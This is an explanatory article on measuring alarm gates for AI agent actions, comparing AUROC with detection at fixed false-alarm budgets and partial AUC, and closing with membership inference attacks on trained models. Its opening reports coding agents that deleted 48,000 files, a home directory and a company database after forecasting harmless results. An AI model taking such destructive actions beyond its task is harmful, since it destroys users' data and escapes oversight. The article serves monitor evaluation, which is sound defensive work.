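# Detection rates at low false-alarm budgets and partial AUROC

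## Alarms on agent actions, and what AUROC averages over

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate and the partial area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve both measure how well a warning signal works for someone who can tolerate few false alarms. Radar engineers devised the ROC curve during the Second World War, and medicine, meteorology and machine learning later adopted it. The curve is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under all of it. AI agents, language models that act through software tools, now run commands on real computers, and researchers have proposed signals that would stop an agent when its expectations may be wrong. They mostly rate these signals by AUROC, but the same signals can rank differently under the two narrower measures.

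Suppose a coding agent has to rebuild a test environment and is about to delete an old folder. Before running the command, the agent forecasts that the deletion will affect only the local files inside that folder. An uncertainty signal then gives the forecast a score, which is higher when the forecast is more likely to be wrong. The command runs if the score is below a chosen threshold and otherwise waits for a person. A rule like this, which blocks, delays or escalates an action based on a score, is called a gate.

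Such forecasts do go wrong. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an incident close to the example. An agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to files stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, on a similar fault in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the variable that holds the user's home directory to set up a temporary directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake.

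In a third case, an agent working for the company PocketOS deleted a storage volume and, with it, the company's database. When the founder asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the hosting provider later restored the data. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what it computed beforehand, but this case, like the other two, is a harmful misprediction, an action that the agent forecast would be acceptable but whose real consequences are harmful.

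A filter on the forecasts cannot catch such an action. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates each candidate action some steps ahead, discards those whose predicted course breaks a safety rule, and defers if none remains. A deletion with a harmless forecast gets through, which is why the second number is needed. The agent in *Look Before You Restore* (2026) repairs degraded images. For each tool it might apply, a model trained on before-and-after records estimates the probabilities of harm, severe harm and benefit, and gives a separate figure for predictive uncertainty. That agent can also act first and check afterwards, because a verifier rolls back edits that turn out badly. A deletion often can't be rolled back, so the gate has to rely on the score.

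### Four outcomes and the curve they trace

Once an action's consequences are known, it falls into one of four categories. A harmful action that sets off the alarm is a detection, or true positive, and a harmful action that doesn't is a miss. A safe action that sets off the alarm is a false alarm, or false positive. The fourth category, safe actions that don't set off the alarm, is by far the largest on most days.

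An action counts as safe here if its consequences are harmless, even if the agent forecast them wrongly. If the agent expected to delete ten temporary files and deleted twelve, stopping it would still have been a false alarm. Published tests usually classify outcomes differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed uncertainty methods for language models and found that existing work largely checks whether a score predicts correct answers. A wrong answer is more common and less serious than a wiped disk, so applying a figure from that literature to harmful actions means assuming that it carries over.

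Two rates describe a gate at any one threshold. Write S for the score and t for the threshold. The definitions in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), a paper on medical tests, then become:

TPR(t) = P(S > t, given that the action is harmful)

FPR(t) = P(S > t, given that the action is safe)

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the detection rate: the share of harmful actions on which the alarm fires. FPR is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe actions on which it fires. Neither depends on how common harmful actions are. That share is the base rate, and it enters through precision, the share of alarms that turn out to concern a harmful action. With a base rate π,

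precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a pair of false-alarm rate and detection rate. As the threshold falls from very high, where the alarm stops no actions, to very low, where it stops them all, the operating point traces the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the signal carries no information, the curve is the diagonal, where the alarm fires at the same rate on harmful and safe actions. The operator chooses one point on the curve at which to run the alarm.

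### AUROC as a chance and as an average

AUROC has two equivalent readings, and the objection to it is easier to see in the second. In the first, someone draws one harmful and one safe action at random and compares their scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes S⁺ for the harmful score and S⁻ for the safe one:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½·P(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 1 means that every harmful action outscores every safe one, and 0.5 is what coin-flipping achieves. The other reading is an area. With u for the false-alarm rate and TPR(u) for the height of the curve at that rate,

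AUROC = ∫ TPR(u) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) explains that this integral is the average detection rate an operator would get by picking the false-alarm rate uniformly at random between 0 and 100%.

AUROC, the integral of the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, equals the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random safe one. Suppose the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn safe action. If there are no ties, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, because the drawn action is equally likely to hold any rank among the safe ones. The detection rate at that threshold is the chance that a random harmful action scores higher. Averaging this rate over all the safe actions therefore gives both the integral and the pairwise probability.

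AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates u, so each range of rates has a weight equal to its width. Rates up to 1% carry 1% of the weight, rates between 1% and 10% carry 9%, and rates above 10% carry 90%. Going from detecting nothing to detecting everything at rates up to 1% would raise a signal's AUROC by 0.01, less than the 0.018 it would gain from a two-percentage-point improvement at every rate above 10%. A signal can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch no harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if its detection rate is zero up to that point and 100% above it.

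The pairwise interpretation of AUROC leads to the same conclusion. With a 1% false-alarm budget, 99 of every 100 safe actions score below the alarm threshold. Nearly all the comparisons in AUROC therefore test whether a harmful action outranks a safe action that would not have set off the alarm.

Whether the heavily weighted region matters depends on how much work each false alarm creates. If an agent system takes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them safe, a false-alarm rate of 10% would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than sixteen hours. At a rate of 1%, it would take about an hour and forty minutes.

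### Two signals and one day of actions

Two invented signals show how far the ranking can reverse. Their ROC curves are made of straight lines, so readers can check the areas by hand. Signal A's curve rises to 60% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, then slowly to 100% detection at 100%. Signal B's curve reaches only 5% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, then 90% at 20% and 100% at 100%.

The area under A's curve is a triangle of 0.003 plus a trapezoid of 0.792, for a total of 0.795. The area under B's curve has three pieces, 0.00025, 0.090 and 0.760, which add up to about 0.85. By AUROC, B is clearly the better signal.

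Suppose the agent system takes 10,000 actions in a day and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. A false-alarm budget of 1% allows about 100 false alarms among the 9,980 safe actions.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Harmful actions A catches | Harmful actions B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 12 | 1 |
| 5% | about 500 | about 12 | about 5 |
| 14.5% | about 1,450 | about 13 | about 13 |
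| 20% | about 2,000 | about 14 | 18 |

Within the budget, A catches 12 of the 20 harmful actions and B catches one. B matches A's detection rate only when both are allowed about 1,450 false alarms a day. B's higher AUROC comes entirely from false-alarm rates above 20%, where it gains 0.089 over A, while below 20% it loses 0.034. An operator who could handle 2,000 false alarms a day would be right to prefer B, so the choice depends on whether any operator could handle that many.

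Even A's alarms are mostly false. At the 1% budget, 12 of about 112 alarms concern a harmful action, a precision of 11%. B's precision is about 1%, and a reviewer who finds one real case in a hundred alarms may well stop looking closely.

An operator deploys a score with a threshold and, as Gao writes, "does not deploy an AUROC". In Gao's formulation, the operator chooses the threshold with the highest detection rate among those whose false-alarm rate stays within the budget. Alternatively, the operator can assign a benefit to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then choose the threshold with the best balance. This is neater in theory, but someone must decide how many minutes of interruption are worth accepting to prevent a wiped repository, and a budget is usually easier to agree on. In both versions, the operator must specify whether false alarms are counted per task or per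 action, because the choice affects the calculation.

### What a given AUROC usually buys

Signals A and B are extreme cases. The simplest benchmark for a more typical signal assumes that safe and harmful scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal spread, with the harmful curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detection rate is Φ(d − z) for a threshold z standard deviations above the safe average.

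For an AUROC of 0.95 the shift d comes to 2.33. The threshold that only 1% of safe scores exceed also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the safe average, which puts it right at the middle of the harmful curve, so half of the harmful actions clear it. Tightening the budget to 0.1% moves the threshold up to 3.09, and then 22% clear it. The same sum for other values gives:

| AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
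|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

These figures fit poorly with the common labels for AUROC values. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives a rough guide in which 0.9 to 1.0 is "excellent". At an AUROC of 0.9, a gate with a 1% false-alarm budget would let through seven in ten harmful actions.

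The table's detection rates depend on the assumption that harmful and safe scores are equally spread. With AUROC held at 0.95, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rises to 75% if the harmful scores spread twice as widely as the safe ones, and drops to 16% if they spread half as widely. Real scores also need not follow normal curves. For example, an agent that rates its confidence in steps of ten produces only a handful of distinct values, so there may be no threshold with a false-alarm rate near 1%. The table can therefore suggest what to expect, but one still has to measure detection at the threshold in question.

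### Why AUROC became the default

The best-known advantage of AUROC is that it needs no threshold. Uncertainty scores come in different units (an entropy, a log-probability, a mark out of ten), so a cutoff that suits one method can't be carried over to another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says the literature prefers threshold-free measures for this reason, because they allow more robust comparisons across models and datasets. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) adds that AUROC is invariant to scale, since rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

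The argument from units is weaker than it looks, though, because researchers can also compare methods whose scores have different units by setting each method's cutoff to give a 1% false-alarm rate. AUROC saves them from having to choose that rate, which still has some value for someone who publishes a general method and has no particular operator to ask.

A second advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't depend on the base rate. Harmful actions are rare, so test sets usually contain a much larger share of them than ordinary traffic does. AUROC is the same on both as long as the harmful and safe cases are each typical of their kind, but precision changes. At its 1% operating point, Signal A has a precision of 98% on a test set that is half harmful, compared with 11% on the working day above.

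Critics count this advantage against AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects AUROC for its own purposes because, when safe cases vastly outnumber the others, even a small false-alarm rate can produce a great many false detections. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common complaint that AUROC is "optimistic" when positives are rare, calling it underspecified and untrue. This defence seems right but incomplete. Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate also ignores the base rate, so ignoring it cannot be what separates the two measures. A low base rate matters because it forces the false-alarm budget down, and AUROC gives almost no weight to the part of the curve at low false-alarm rates.

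AUROC also uses all the data. With 20 harmful and 9,980 safe actions, it is computed from 199,600 pairs of one harmful and one safe action. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm budget depends on only the hundred or so highest safe scores, and the threshold for 0.1% on about ten. In a test with only 200 safe actions, a 1% budget allows two false alarms, so one unusual score can shift the measured detection rate a lot. AUROC from the same test will be much steadier, but it doesn't measure the detection rate at that budget.

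AUROC is also used out of custom. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that about 60% used AUROC. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) credits the metric to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), and its use has since spread from single answers to agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) rates its uncertainty scores for customer-service agents by AUROC explicitly because the metric is standard in language-model research.

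Some work on agents reports a second measure alongside AUROC, and the two don't always agree. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step in a team of language-model agents by adding the uncertainty inherited from earlier messages to the step's own. It reports AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when discarding the most uncertain outputs first removes errors early. On average, the method improved both. In one arrangement, with medical questions and the model's own stated confidence as the starting point, AUROC rose from 0.693 to 0.731 while the rejection ratio fell from 0.355 to 0.337. These differences are small and may be noise, but the measures can diverge this way because AUROC rewards better ranking anywhere, while the rejection ratio depends more on which outputs are discarded first.

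Three measures cover only the part of the ROC curve that an operator can use. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the height of the curve at the budget. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* points out that this measure comes with a definite decision rule, unlike the full or partial AUC. The partial AUC is the area under the curve between two chosen false-alarm rates, usually zero and the budget. It leaves out the region that *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes as possibly irrelevant or clinically unacceptable. The alarm-budget curve plots the detection rate against the number of alarms, or against the share of all cases that trigger an alarm, so a team with time for fifty reviews a day can read off the detection rate at fifty alarms.

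All three require someone to choose a limit or a range of interest. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) finds the partial AUC unsatisfying because its cutoff is subjective and has to come from outside the data. That is fair, but AUROC involves a similar choice, because it weights all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100% equally, and hardly any operator values them equally.

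## Partial AUC: from reading head scans to rating detectors

Partial AUC came out of radiology, where researchers in the 1980s wanted to know whether doctors read scans better when they know the patient's history. In McNeil (1983), four readers rated 89 computed tomography (CT) scans of the head, knowing only each patient's age and sex, then rated them again several weeks later with the complete neurological history. The history raised the average area under the whole ROC curve from 94.4% to 97.7%, a statistically significant gain.

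McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, compared two such curves over a limited range of false-alarm rates, fixed in advance. The data were published ratings of head CT scans with and without clinical history, probably from McNeil's experiment. Ratings on a scale give only a few points on an ROC curve, one for each step of the scale, so McClish needed a model to fill in the rest. The model assumes that a reader's suspicion follows one normal curve for healthy patients and another for ill ones, with different averages and spreads. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, write the resulting ROC curve as

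TPR(u) = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(u)),

where u is the false-alarm rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The number a is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the ill patients' scores, and b is the healthy patients' spread divided by the ill patients' spread.

McClish estimated the curve from the ratings and computed the area under the chosen stretch by numerical integration. *An analytic expression for the binormal partial area under the ROC curve* later gave exact formulas for that area. McClish also derived variance estimates, which indicate how far the area could be off by chance. These estimates allow for two sets of readings of the same scans. A scan that is hard to read without the history is probably still hard with it, so the errors in the two curves are related, and ignoring this would make a test of the difference between them inaccurate.

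Over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, the readings with and without history did not differ significantly. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* reports that they did differ significantly at exactly 10%, and that McClish offered no clinical interpretation. This is plausibly because both curves start at zero, so the stretch near zero adds little difference but much uncertainty. If the scans were McNeil's, fewer than nine healthy patients can have been in the top tenth of healthy scores, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In the example that introduced the method, the results differed between the average detection rate up to the budget and the detection rate at the budget.

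### The mean detection rate within a budget

For a range from zero to the false-alarm budget u, the partial AUC is

pAUC(u) = ∫ TPR(v) dv, taken from v = 0 to v = u.

Divided by u, it is the mean detection rate within the budget.

Like AUROC, the area is also a probability. Let q be the score that a share u of safe actions exceed. Dodd and Pepe show that

pAUC(u) = P(S⁺ > S⁻ and S⁻ > q),

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful action and S⁻ that of a random safe one. Since a share u of safe actions score above q, dividing by u turns this into a conditional probability:

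pAUC(u)/u = P(S⁺ > S⁻, given that S⁻ > q).

The comparison is the same as in AUROC, except that the safe action comes only from the top share u of safe scores. With a 10% budget, a harmful action has to outscore a safe action drawn from the highest-scoring tenth.

*Regression Analysis for the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Cai and Dodd, 2008) gives a way to compute the partial AUC one harmful action at a time. Each harmful action contributes the budget minus the share of safe actions that score at least as high, or nothing if that share exceeds the budget. The partial AUC is the average contribution. With a budget of 10%, a harmful action that outscores every safe one contributes 0.10, one that 3% of safe actions match or outscore contributes 0.07, and one that 40% match or outscore contributes nothing.

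The detection rate at 10% would count the 0.10 and the 0.07 equally as detections, whereas partial AUC gives a harmful action more credit the further its score is above the threshold. Because an ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, the mean detection rate within a budget can't be higher than the detection rate at the budget, so it is a conservative estimate for an operator who plans to use the whole budget.

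A perfect signal has a partial AUC of u, as Cai and Dodd note, and a useless one has u²/2, the area under the diagonal. At u = 0.10 these are 0.10 and 0.005. Both invented signals from the earlier example fall between these values. Signal A, which catches most harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate but has the lower AUROC, has a partial AUC of 0.0586, and signal B has 0.0229. Their mean detection rates within the 10% budget are 59% and 23%, so restricting the range reverses their AUROC ranking.

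### Raw, averaged and rescaled values

Raw areas are awkward to read because their maximum depends on the range. McClish proposed a rescaling that always gives a perfect signal 1 and a useless one 0.5, to match the familiar scale of AUROC. With the values for a range from zero to u filled in, the formula is

rescaled pAUC = ½·[1 + (pAUC(u) − u²/2) / (u − u²/2)].

For A at u = 0.10, the area exceeds that of a useless detector by 0.0536, out of a possible 0.095. On a scale where a useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.59.

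The same result can therefore be reported as 0.0586, 0.59 or 0.78, and software packages differ in which one they return. In Python, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* returns the rescaled value whenever the user sets a maximum false-alarm rate. In R, pROC returns the raw area unless the user turns on the correction, as documented in *Compute the area under the ROC curve*. A paper that reports only "partial AUC at 10%" might mean any of the three. A reader who compared A's mean detection rate of 0.59 with B's rescaled value of 0.59 would wrongly conclude that the signals were equally good.

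The rescaled value also makes a signal look better than it is, because 0.5, the value for a random signal, is close to the bottom of the scale. A signal that catches no harmful actions within a 10% budget still gets 0.47, and within a 1% budget it gets 0.497. For small budgets, doubling the rescaled value and subtracting one gives roughly the mean detection rate. A reader used to AUROC would hardly guess that a rescaled 0.65 means about 30% of harmful actions are above the threshold on average. The 0.5 baseline does work well for testing whether a signal differs from a random one, which MedCalc, a statistics package, does by comparing the rescaled value's confidence interval with 0.5.

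| Range of false-alarm rates | Mean detection, A | Mean detection, B | Rescaled, A | Rescaled, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 30% | 2.5% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0 to 10% | 59% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0 to 20% | 62% | 45% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 100% | 80% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

All the values in the table rise as the range widens, although neither signal changes. Ma, Bandos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On use of partial area under the ROC curve* that the rescaled value rises with the range for the kinds of ROC curve common in practice. The effect can be large. A signal with an AUROC of 0.95, whose harmful and safe scores follow normal distributions of equal spread, has a rescaled partial AUC of 0.69 up to a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.84 up to 10%.

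Rescaled scores over different ranges therefore aren't comparable, even though they share a scale. A score of 0.84 up to 10% isn't evidence of a better detector than 0.75 up to 1%, and neither is comparable to an AUROC. Two signals tested on the same cases over the same range are still comparable because the widening affects both, and rescaling never changes their order because it applies the same linear formula to each. For a gate, the mean detection rate is usually better to report because it has a meaning outside the formula, but it also needs its range stated beside it.

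### Choosing the range

*Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* objects that the cutoff is subjective. This complaint is harder to answer, because the outcome of a comparison can depend strongly on the chosen range, as *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns. For example, signal A has a larger partial AUC than signal B when the range runs from zero to any limit up to about 37%, and B has the larger one when the limit is higher. A researcher who saw both curves first could therefore choose a limit that favors either signal.

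The remedy is to choose the limits first, as McClish did. Dodd and Pepe want the limits to follow from the costs of a false positive and the benefits of a true one, and they concede that this takes input from specialists in health services and economics. An operator of agents can set the limit more easily, from the time available for review. That limit may be debatable, but the operator can defend it without having seen any scores. Where several operators with different budgets will use the signal, a developer can report results at two or three limits. If the ranking reverses between limits, the reversal helps show which operators the signal suits.

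Even with a well-chosen limit, partial AUC can rank the wrong signal higher, because it includes false-alarm rates well below the budget. An operator with time for every alarm has no reason to run the gate at those rates. At a 20% false-alarm rate, B detects 90% of harmful actions and A detects 68%, so an operator who will run the gate at exactly 20% should pick B. But partial AUC ranks A higher, because A's mean detection rate within a 20% budget is 62% and B's is 45%. For these signals, partial AUC and the detection rate at the budget disagree at every budget between 14.5% and 37%.

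Partial AUC is therefore most suitable when the threshold will vary within the range, for instance because fewer reviewers work at night. If the budget is fixed and the operator will use all of it, the detection rate at that budget is a more direct measure. A compromise is to use a narrow range that ends at the budget. *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* points out that partial AUC over a narrow enough range of false-alarm rates amounts to the detection rate at one of them. For a 20% budget, the area between 18% and 20% would rank B first, and it would depend less on any single safe score than the detection rate at one point.

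### How much data a narrow range needs

The partial area over a narrow false-alarm range depends on the few highest safe scores, so the measured area can be far from the true one. Cai and Dodd simulated a medical test whose mean detection rate up to a 20% false-alarm rate was 36%. With 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, the standard error of the area was 0.011, or 5.5 percentage points of mean detection, so a 95% interval would extend about 11 points either way. Doubling both groups cut the standard error to about 4 points. Two gates that differ by five points would be hard to tell apart in a test of that size.

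Fitting normal curves, as McClish did, makes better use of a small sample because every score helps determine the curve's shape. It can also give badly wrong estimates. Dodd and Pepe simulated a disease in which 30% of patients scored far above healthy people while the other 70% scored exactly like them. The true mean detection rate up to a 20% false-alarm rate is then about 37%, but a method that fitted a normal-curve ROC to that range alone gave 22%. McClish's approach, which models the scores themselves, had the largest bias of the methods they compared. Counting pairs directly had very little bias but somewhat larger random error. Dodd and Pepe recommend this method, with standard errors from the bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and recomputes the area each time.

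The simulated disease seems like a realistic model of an uncertainty signal. The score may be high when an agent's reasoning contains doubts about a command, but ordinary when the agent has misread what a folder contains and nothing in its context points to the mistake. Harmful mispredictions would then fall into two groups, and a single normal curve would describe neither. Direct counting is safer here, though it requires more safe cases.

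How many more safe cases are needed depends on what one wants guaranteed. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) proves a bound on how far the partial AUC in a sample can overstate the true one. The term that involves safe cases is inversely proportional to the width of the range and to the square root of the number of safe cases. Ignoring logarithms, narrowing the range from 10% to 1% would take a hundred times as many safe cases to keep that term the same. The bound covers every scoring rule a training method might choose, so the error for a single fixed signal is usually much smaller. Ma and colleagues found cases in which the uncertainty of the rescaled value fell as the range narrowed, contrary to common belief.

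The same goes for statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference between two signals. The worry about power is greatest when one ROC curve lies above the other throughout, because AUROC and partial AUC then agree on the ranking and using the whole curve seems to add evidence. *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve* (Ma, Bandos and Gur, 2015) tested this with three families of simulated curves. For strongly bent curves built from normal distributions, widening the range often increased the difference between the areas disproportionately, which increased power. For curves close to straight lines, comparing only part of the curve was more powerful. The paper argues that straight stretches carry little information, so leaving them out can help.

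Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *A non parametric method for the comparison of partial areas*, describe the usual comparison of full areas as insensitive when the curves cross. Zhang (1998), in *A nonparametric method of comparing the partial areas*, gives an example in which two tests have the same full area but differ significantly in each part of it, because one test's gains in one part cancel its losses in another.

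So full AUROC has the advantage for bent curves that don't cross, and a developer with few safe cases may reasonably use it to show that one signal is better. Measuring detection within the budget still requires enough safe cases in the top share, but it is now fairly easy to work out the number beforehand. *Ready to ROC?*, a tutorial on power analysis, provides code for partial AUC, though a single run with 1,000 simulations can take one to two hours because of bootstrapping.

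### Partial areas that also count safe cases

AUROC treats harmful and safe cases alike. It is the mean detection rate, and also the mean share of safe actions that pass across all detection rates. Partial AUC is just a mean detection rate, and safe cases affect it only by setting the limits of the range.

Walter's *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* (2005) counts this loss of symmetry among several disadvantages of the partial area and concludes that the full area is preferable on balance. The paper is about meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies into one summary curve. In that setting, the partial area was rather sensitive to differences between the studies, while the full area was not, and comparisons became harder when the range depended on the data in the studies. Those are good reasons for caution when pooling published results on agent monitors from different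 test sets, but they matter less when one operator compares two signals on the same actions with a budget set in advance. The asymmetry is also partly deliberate, since the operator has already decided how many false alarms are acceptable and wants to know the detection rate within that limit.

*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* restores the symmetry by averaging the area under the chosen stretch of the curve with the area to the right of that stretch, which reflects the safe cases that pass. The values for consecutive stretches add up to AUROC. In one comparison over the leftmost part of the curve, ordinary partial AUC was higher for a neural network, whose curve rose faster in the middle of the range. The concordant version was higher for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, whose curve finished the range at a higher detection rate.

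A little algebra explains the disagreement. For a range from zero to u, the concordant partial AUC equals

pAUC(u) + ½·(1 − u)·TPR(u).

With u = 0.10, pAUC can't exceed 0.10, while the other term can reach 0.45. For A the two terms are 0.059 and 0.286, and for B they are 0.023 and 0.204. At small budgets, then, the concordant measure is roughly half the detection rate at the budget, plus a modest correction from the partial area. It may suit someone who wants pieces that sum to AUROC, but an operator could report TPR(u) alone and lose little information.

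Jiang (1996), in *A Receiver Operating-Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic-Tests*, restricts the detection rate instead of the false-alarm rate, for cases in which doctors must not miss disease. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the study compared a computer with radiologists at telling malignant from benign growths on mammograms. It considered only detection rates of 90% and above, because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The computer was significantly better over that range (p = 0.03) but not over the full area under the curve (p = 0.21).

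This version suits a gate in front of irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database and its backups. The operator would set a minimum detection rate and measure how many safe actions still pass without an alarm. Signal B is better under this rule. It needs a false-alarm rate of 20% to detect 90% of harmful actions, while A needs 75%. Averaged over detection rates from 90% to 100%, B lets 40% of safe actions through and A lets through 12%. Both signals raise many false alarms, but a team might accept an alarm on most database deletions if they are rare.

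Some gates must meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate. The two-way partial AUC, the subject of *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*, counts only the area within both limits. Suppose a company allows false alarms on at most 10% of safe actions and considers a gate worthless if it catches fewer than half the harmful ones. A then gets about 21% of the available area, and B gets zero because it detects only 45% of harmful actions at the 10% limit. This makes sense if both limits are firm. It is less helpful during development, because every signal that falls short gets zero and the measure doesn't show which is closest.

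### Training a detector on partial AUC

Developers can also use partial AUC as a training objective, so that a detector learns to do well within the budget from the start. A developer who trains on AUROC wants each harmful example to outscore each safe one. The number of failures changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimize directly, so the usual method replaces each comparison with a smooth enough penalty, such as

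max(0, 1 − (S⁺ − S⁻)).

The penalty is zero if the harmful example scores at least one unit higher than the safe one. Below that margin, the penalty grows steadily as the gap shrinks or reverses. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs. With 100 harmful and 10,000 safe examples, that average covers a million pairs.

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *A Structural SVM Based Approach for Optimizing Partial AUC*, built a method that trains directly on the area between any two false-alarm rates. With a 1% budget, only the 100 highest-scoring safe examples enter the objective, which leaves 10,000 pairs. Optimizing this is difficult because these 100 examples change during training. When training lowers some of their scores, other safe examples take their places, so the set of relevant pairs depends on the detector being trained.

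Their longer 2016 paper shows why this is manageable if the range starts at zero. The highest-scoring safe examples incur the largest penalties, so the objective is the largest average penalty that any 100 safe examples could produce. For a detector that scores by a weighted sum of features, each such average is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points for training to get stuck in), and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. If the range starts above zero, for example at 18% to 20%, the objective leaves out the highest-scoring safe examples and the argument fails. Narasimhan and Agarwal then either train on a looser convex objective or write the penalty as the difference of two convex functions, in which case training may find a solution that is only locally best.

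An example with four positives and five negatives shows how the two objectives can favour different scoring rules. The first rule ranks 14 of the 20 positive-negative pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.70. The second ranks 12 correctly, an AUROC of 0.60, but it places two positives above every negative, while the first places only one there. Training on AUROC would favour the first rule, and training on partial AUC for false-alarm rates up to 20% would favour the second. On real and benchmark data, training on partial AUC gave a higher partial AUC than training on the full area in most cases.

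Others had already turned to partial AUC for detection problems with tight false-alarm budgets. The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, scored entries for breast cancer detection by a variant of partial AUC over a range the organizers considered clinically relevant. *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* trained on the range of false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. In 2026, researchers trained a monitor for AI agents on partial AUC.

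Training on partial AUC makes a detector more dependent on correct labels. If an annotator has marked a harmful action as safe, a good detector will give it a high score, which puts it among the few safe examples whose scores training pushes down hardest. In the example above, one such mistake among 10,000 safe examples would account for one in 10,000 training pairs under AUROC and one in 100 under a 1% partial AUC. Someone should read the highest-scoring safe examples before training on them, and with a 1% budget there are only 100 to read.

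## Membership inference: detection at very low false-positive rates

Privacy researchers also rate detectors at low false-alarm rates, but at far lower ones than radiologists did, often 0.1% or less. Their detector is a membership inference attack, which uses a trained model's outputs to infer whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain cancer, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis. The attack scores each record. Members of the training set correspond to harmful actions and non-members to safe ones, so a false alarm is a non-member wrongly labeled a member.

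The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a record, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this attack on an image classifier. They trained it on 25,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and kept another 25,000 as non-members.

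The attack's balanced accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, was 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members. The attack could therefore identify only non-members with confidence, and the fact that a picture was not in the training data rarely needs to be kept private.

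### Sure of a few, or slightly right about everyone

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to argue against average measures. Attack A determines membership with certainty for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, even though A completely exposes some people and B is practically useless.

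A's AUROC is also close to chance. The paper puts it at about 51%, and exact arithmetic gives 50.05%, which is lower than the weak loss attack's AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, though, A detects about 0.1% of members, a hundred times as many as random guessing would, while B does no better than guessing. The argument assumes that exposing even one person with certainty is a privacy breach, however well the model protects everyone else, and under that assumption an average is of little use.

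### Eight earlier attacks under the new measure

Carlini and colleagues then re-ran eight published attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and, where the method allowed, on a language model trained on WikiText-103 (encyclopedia text). Most of the attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn how the target model is likely to behave.

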